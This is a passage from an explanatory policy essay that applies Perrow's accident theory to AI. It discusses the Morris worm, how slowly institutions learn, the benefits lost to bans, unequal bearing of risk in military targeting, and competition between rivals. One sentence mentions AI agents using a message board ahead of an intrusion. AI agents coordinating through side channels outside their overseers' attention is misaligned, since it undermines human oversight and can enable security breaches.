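FAI argues instead that society may reasonably decide an accident costs less than rebuilding a technology, and that accidents also lead people to create better institutions. Its main example is the Morris worm. In November 1988, administrators who mostly did not know one another worked out a defense against it overnight. The network had depended on a few people who happened to have each other's phone numbers, and participants at a meeting five days later concluded that someone needed to be in charge. Their conclusion led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers.

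FAI warns that banning whole categories of experiments could slow progress without making anyone safer, especially if nobody builds the capacity to respond when an experiment escapes. The worm is a good example of how a fairly minor accident can prepare people for deliberate attacks.

Perrow did consider this choice, however, contrary to what the essay claims. His third group of technologies, those to tolerate and improve, has accidents that society should accept while working to reduce them. The disagreement is about which uses of AI belong in that group. Institutions can learn from an accident only if they survive it and investigators can explain it, so the argument is strong for coding assistants but weak for nuclear command. FAI itself accepts that society should try to limit the damage where a failure could be catastrophic.

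Learning also takes time. The essay describes about 15 years of work after 1988, and when the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no response team. It concedes that society does not have that long this time. AI companies now replace their leading models within months, so institutions that learned at the earlier pace would be studying models that hardly anyone still used. People also do not always learn from an accident in time to prevent the next one. OpenAI's staff saw agents using the message board in May 2026, two months before the intrusion.

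### Benefits that people would lose

Every restriction also deprives people of some benefits. For example, if Waymo is right that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, they would have about 180 over a distance in which human drivers would have 1,000. A government that banned the cars for fear of a rare citywide failure should expect about 820 more injury crashes over that distance.

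These losses are easy to overlook in Perrow's chart because they happen one at a time and never look like a catastrophe. The pollution he left out of his analysis of nuclear power was the same kind of harm, and he changed his view after giving it more weight. Anyone applying his rule to AI should therefore include the harm that continues while a useful system is unavailable. Anthropic's delay would cause little such harm if useful capabilities arrived only two or three days later, as the dangerous ones do in the forecast.

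Adding up benefits and harms doesn't show who receives them. Perrow objected to cost-benefit analysis partly for this reason, and distinguished risks that people choose from risks that others impose on them. A software company that uses a coding assistant gets the benefit and bears much of the risk. The children in Minab bore the risk of faster targeting and got none of its benefit, so the time it saved military planners is a weak justification for that risk.

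The remaining difficulty is competition from rivals. In the 1980s, American companies argued that strict rules on genetic engineering would hand the market to Japan. Perrow answered that the public would get the same benefits by buying the products from Japanese companies. His answer works for AI that discovers drugs or writes office software, since people can buy those from abroad too, but not for weapons, because a rival's advantage in weapons puts a country in danger. A government is unlikely to give up a military use of AI unless it can check that its rivals have done the same, and the unwritten agreement from Shenzhen provides no way to check.
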